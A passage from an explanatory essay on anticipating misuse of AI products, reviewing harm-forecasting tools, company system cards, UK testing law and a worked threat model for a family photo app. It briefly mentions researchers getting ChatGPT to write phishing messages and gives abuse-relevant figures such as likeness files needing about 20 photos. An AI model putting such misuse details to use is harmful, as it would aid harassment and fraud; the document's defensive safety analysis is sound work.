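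*BLIP* gives developers real examples of harm from social media, voice assistants and virtual reality. Pang and colleagues used a language model to search 42,405 technology articles for reports of such harm and to summarise the 2,616 that remained after filtering. In a check of 50 summaries, 84% were accurate. The catalogue can help developers avoid repeating others' mistakes, but it contains only harms that journalists have already reported.

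While a developer is still writing instructions for a language model, *Farsight* (2024) shows related news reports and suggests uses, the people they would affect and possible harms. The developer can edit these suggestions. The full version displays them as a branching diagram, while a lighter version only lists them in a sidebar.

The newest tool comes from Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*. It compares a product with 2,034 past incidents and ranks them by relevance. The score is

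relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β · s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature, such as the type of technology, and 0 otherwise. The βs are weights learned in training, s measures how similar the two descriptions are, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A shared type of technology has a weight of 1.178, which multiplies the odds corresponding to the score by about 3.2 (e¹·¹⁷⁸). A shared way of interacting with the user multiplies them by only 1.6.

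For an email marketing product, *RiskLens* recommended an incident in which researchers got ChatGPT to write convincing phishing messages. A simpler program that compared only the wording chose one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge. The weights in *RiskLens* suit direct misuse, where the next incident is likely to involve similar technology. They may be less helpful for recombination, where the other product involved is often of a different kind.

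| Tool | Who tried it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AHA!* | 9 responsible AI specialists | Nothing | They found harms they thought they would have missed |
| *BLIP* | 9 computer science researchers | Memory, then a web search | 7.0 extra harms each, after 6.1 from memory and 3.9 from searching |
| *Farsight* | 42 Google employees | A written guide | 2.4 more harms without help afterwards (3.0 for the lighter version), against 0.1 fewer with the guide |
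| *RiskLens* | 21 people, mostly from universities | Their own earlier plans | Higher self-ratings on all 11 measures |

The *Farsight* trial is the most informative because it assigned people to different tools at random. Each person listed possible harms from an email summariser, used their assigned tool on a different product, then listed possible harms from an article summariser without help. People who had used either version of *Farsight* listed more harms, and were more likely than those given a guide instead to start thinking about deliberate misuse. But the extra harms were no more likely or severe on average.

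Even that last finding is shaky, because the raters' agreement was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 would be perfect. All seven had experience of responsible AI, and four had worked on the paper. If they cannot agree on which harms matter, a product team with a list of 20 will struggle to decide which to fix first.

The researchers in *BLIP* always used the tool last, after they had used up their easiest ideas. That makes the seven extra harms more impressive, but they had also had longer to think. *RiskLens* had no control group, so the participants might have improved their plans just by spending more time on them. GPT-4o chose *RiskLens*'s recommendations over the simpler program's in 86% of comparisons, but GPT-4o had supplied the ratings used to train *RiskLens*. One of the *RiskLens* researchers checked a sample of 50 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o's choice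 in 86% of them.

All these trials stop before anyone releases a product. They count ideas, minutes and opinions, but not victims. A better study would give the tool to a randomly chosen half of a large group of product teams, then compare which safeguards the two halves added and how many reports of abuse they received over the next year. Companies would have to share figures they normally keep private, and teams that look harder for abuse may also record more of it. Finding enough willing teams might be the hardest part, since Pang and colleagues cite interviews with 20 computer science researchers, none of whom was actively using methods of this kind.

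### What companies test now

Large AI companies publish system cards for many new models, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Some of this testing is automated. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (2023) describes a system in which experts build sets of test cases for each kind of harm, and language models test the product and evaluate its output. A company can rerun these tests on every new version, and doing the same work by hand would be slow and unpleasant.

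OpenAI's system cards show how its tests vary with the medium. In 2024, GPT-4o occasionally imitated a tester's voice, so OpenAI allowed only preset voices and added a classifier to detect others. The 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini covered requests to identify people in pictures, but not the models' ability to work out where someone took a photograph. Later that year, the card for the video generator Sora 2 gave separate results for sexual content that used a real person's likeness. At launch, OpenAI also blocked uploads of realistic pictures of people and asked those who wanted to appear in videos to record themselves first.

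These cards cover only the categories a company thought to include, which may leave out humiliating edits without nudity. The scores are also easy to misread, since a model that blocks 98% of abusive requests will still fulfil 20,000 out of every million.

In April 2024 the child protection organisation Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human published safety-by-design principles for generative AI. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and Civitai committed to look for child sexual abuse material in their training data, build safeguards into their products and report on their progress. The principles concern children, so Civitai could sign up and still host models for generating likenesses of adult women for another year. The progress reports rely heavily on the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence of policies than of results.

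Developers who test whether an image model can produce child abuse imagery may commit a crime if it does, because making or possessing such images is generally illegal, even for safety purposes. They can test a text filter with no image generator attached, but this doesn't show what the model would produce when the filter misses something.

In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child protection groups carry out such tests, and it added the proposal to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act in April 2026. The Act alone did not allow anyone to start testing, because regulations must first set out who may test and under what conditions.

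### A worked example

Suppose a small company is about to release Attic, a photo app for families. It groups pictures by face, so a user who names her grandfather once can find every photograph of him. Its editor fills any area the user marks with newly generated content. A classifier keeps nude pictures out of the shared family album. The company is now considering a button that searches the web for more pictures of the same person.

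The team first asks what each function would do if somebody reversed its goal. Someone holding a partner's unlocked phone could use the nudity classifier to find every intimate picture in the library. Attic therefore never displays the classifier's score or sorts by it, and the team tests whether any search term brings those pictures up. Face grouping is meant to help users find people they know, but the web search button would let them find strangers too, so the team drops the button. An editor meant to flatter people could also be used to humiliate them, so the tests have to cover injuries, insulting captions and religious dress as well as nudity.

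Next, the team asks who appears in the pictures without having agreed to it. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from speech generators, distinguishes people who interact with an AI system from people who are its subject. Almost everyone in a family's wedding photographs is only a subject. Attic cannot ask all the guests for permission, so it keeps their face embeddings on the user's phone and blocks edits that make anyone look undressed or injured. The block will annoy a user who wants to add a fake scar to his own Halloween picture. The team tests with AI-made pictures of clothed adults with many skin tones, so that no real person has to be shown as a victim.

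The third question is which common tool someone could combine with the product to cause harm. Ding and colleagues sort the technology behind AI-made intimate images into 11 types, which cover making the images, spreading them, helping people discover them, supplying infrastructure and taking payment. Going through the list, the team notices that Attic could help someone make the images. A likeness file needs as few as 20 photographs of one person, and face grouping collects them automatically. The team tests how quickly a user can export 20 cropped faces, then changes the default so that Attic exports only whole photographs. This is a small obstacle because anyone can crop a picture elsewhere, and the team would not delay the release for it.

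Finally, the team estimates what one user could do in an hour. At 20 seconds per edit, a user could make 180 attempts. If the team's tests show that the filter misses 5% of attempts to undress someone, a persistent user would get about nine pictures. If Attic switches off editing for a day after three refusals, the chance of getting even one picture before the pause falls to about 14% (1 − 0.95³).

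This calculation treats every attempt as independent, but a user who finds a request that works can repeat it. The testers therefore need to make long series of attempts as well as single ones. The pause will also stop some innocent users. If the filter wrongly refuses 1% of ordinary edits, about one in 1,000 users who make 20 edits will get three refusals.

The team decided before testing to accept a miss rate of at most 1%. Showing that a filter meets this limit takes about 300 attempts with no misses, because a filter with a 1% miss rate would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Attic's filter has a miss rate of 5%, so it fails. The company releases face grouping and the editing of backgrounds and objects, but withholds the editing of people until the filter improves. This also blocks some harmless edits, such as removing a stain from a shirt.

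Slupska (2021), in *Security Through Care*, turns Shostack's last question into a duty to monitor a product for abuse and check the threat model against what happens. For Attic, that means having someone whose job is to read reports and letting people submit them without an account, so that a woman whose cousin has edited her photograph can report the picture without installing the app.

### Hindsight, dual use and rivals

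Past misuse looks predictable in hindsight, but careful people predicted misuse of GPT-2 and then saw almost none for nine months. Criticism of xAI and the makers of FindFace doesn't depend on hindsight, because xAI had warnings months before the outcry over Grok, and FindFace's makers had already tried their search on pictures from pornography.

No one has fairly tested how well these methods work without hindsight. Researchers could give developers an old product description, hide everything that happened afterwards, and count both the correct predictions and the false alarms. Tang and colleagues came closest, training *RiskLens* on records up to October 2024 and testing it on 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o preferred *RiskLens*'s choice of incident for 85% of the products, but this measured whether an incident seemed relevant to a product, not whether the product later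 hurt anyone.

A second objection is that every capability is dual-use, so a checklist will flag everything. *AHA!* produced 800 answers per system, which suggests that this is a real problem. In Hutchings's harder version of the objection, a parent checking that a child has reached school and a man spying on his partner use location tracking in technically the same way, so a developer cannot remove the abuse without breaking the feature.

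Hutchings proposes making secret monitoring harder, even if this adds some friction for honest users. Developers can often limit misuse without removing a function. Slack kept its invitations, and 30 of the face-swap apps in the audit blocked every nude picture but still swapped faces. The questions about Attic also sort the flags by how much damage one person could do and how quickly. The flag on exporting family photographs led to one changed default, while the flag on the web search button was a reason not to ship.

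There is good evidence for the third objection, that rivals will release the capability anyway. Students copied GPT-2, and a small Russian company offered the kind of face search that Google had withheld. The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because one careless release can supply everyone, and much weaker for a finished product with many millions of users. A harasser who wanted a chatbot to post undressed pictures of women under their own photographs had to use Grok. The students behind I-XRAY had to assemble their system themselves, whereas Meta could have put the same function into millions of pairs of glasses.

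Rules that apply to every company would weaken this objection further, because careful developers would no longer lose customers to careless ones. In Britain, Ofcom has published guidance on protecting women and girls online, but Nurse and Sugiura point out that it is voluntary. Campaigners want the government to make it compulsory and penalise companies that ignore it.
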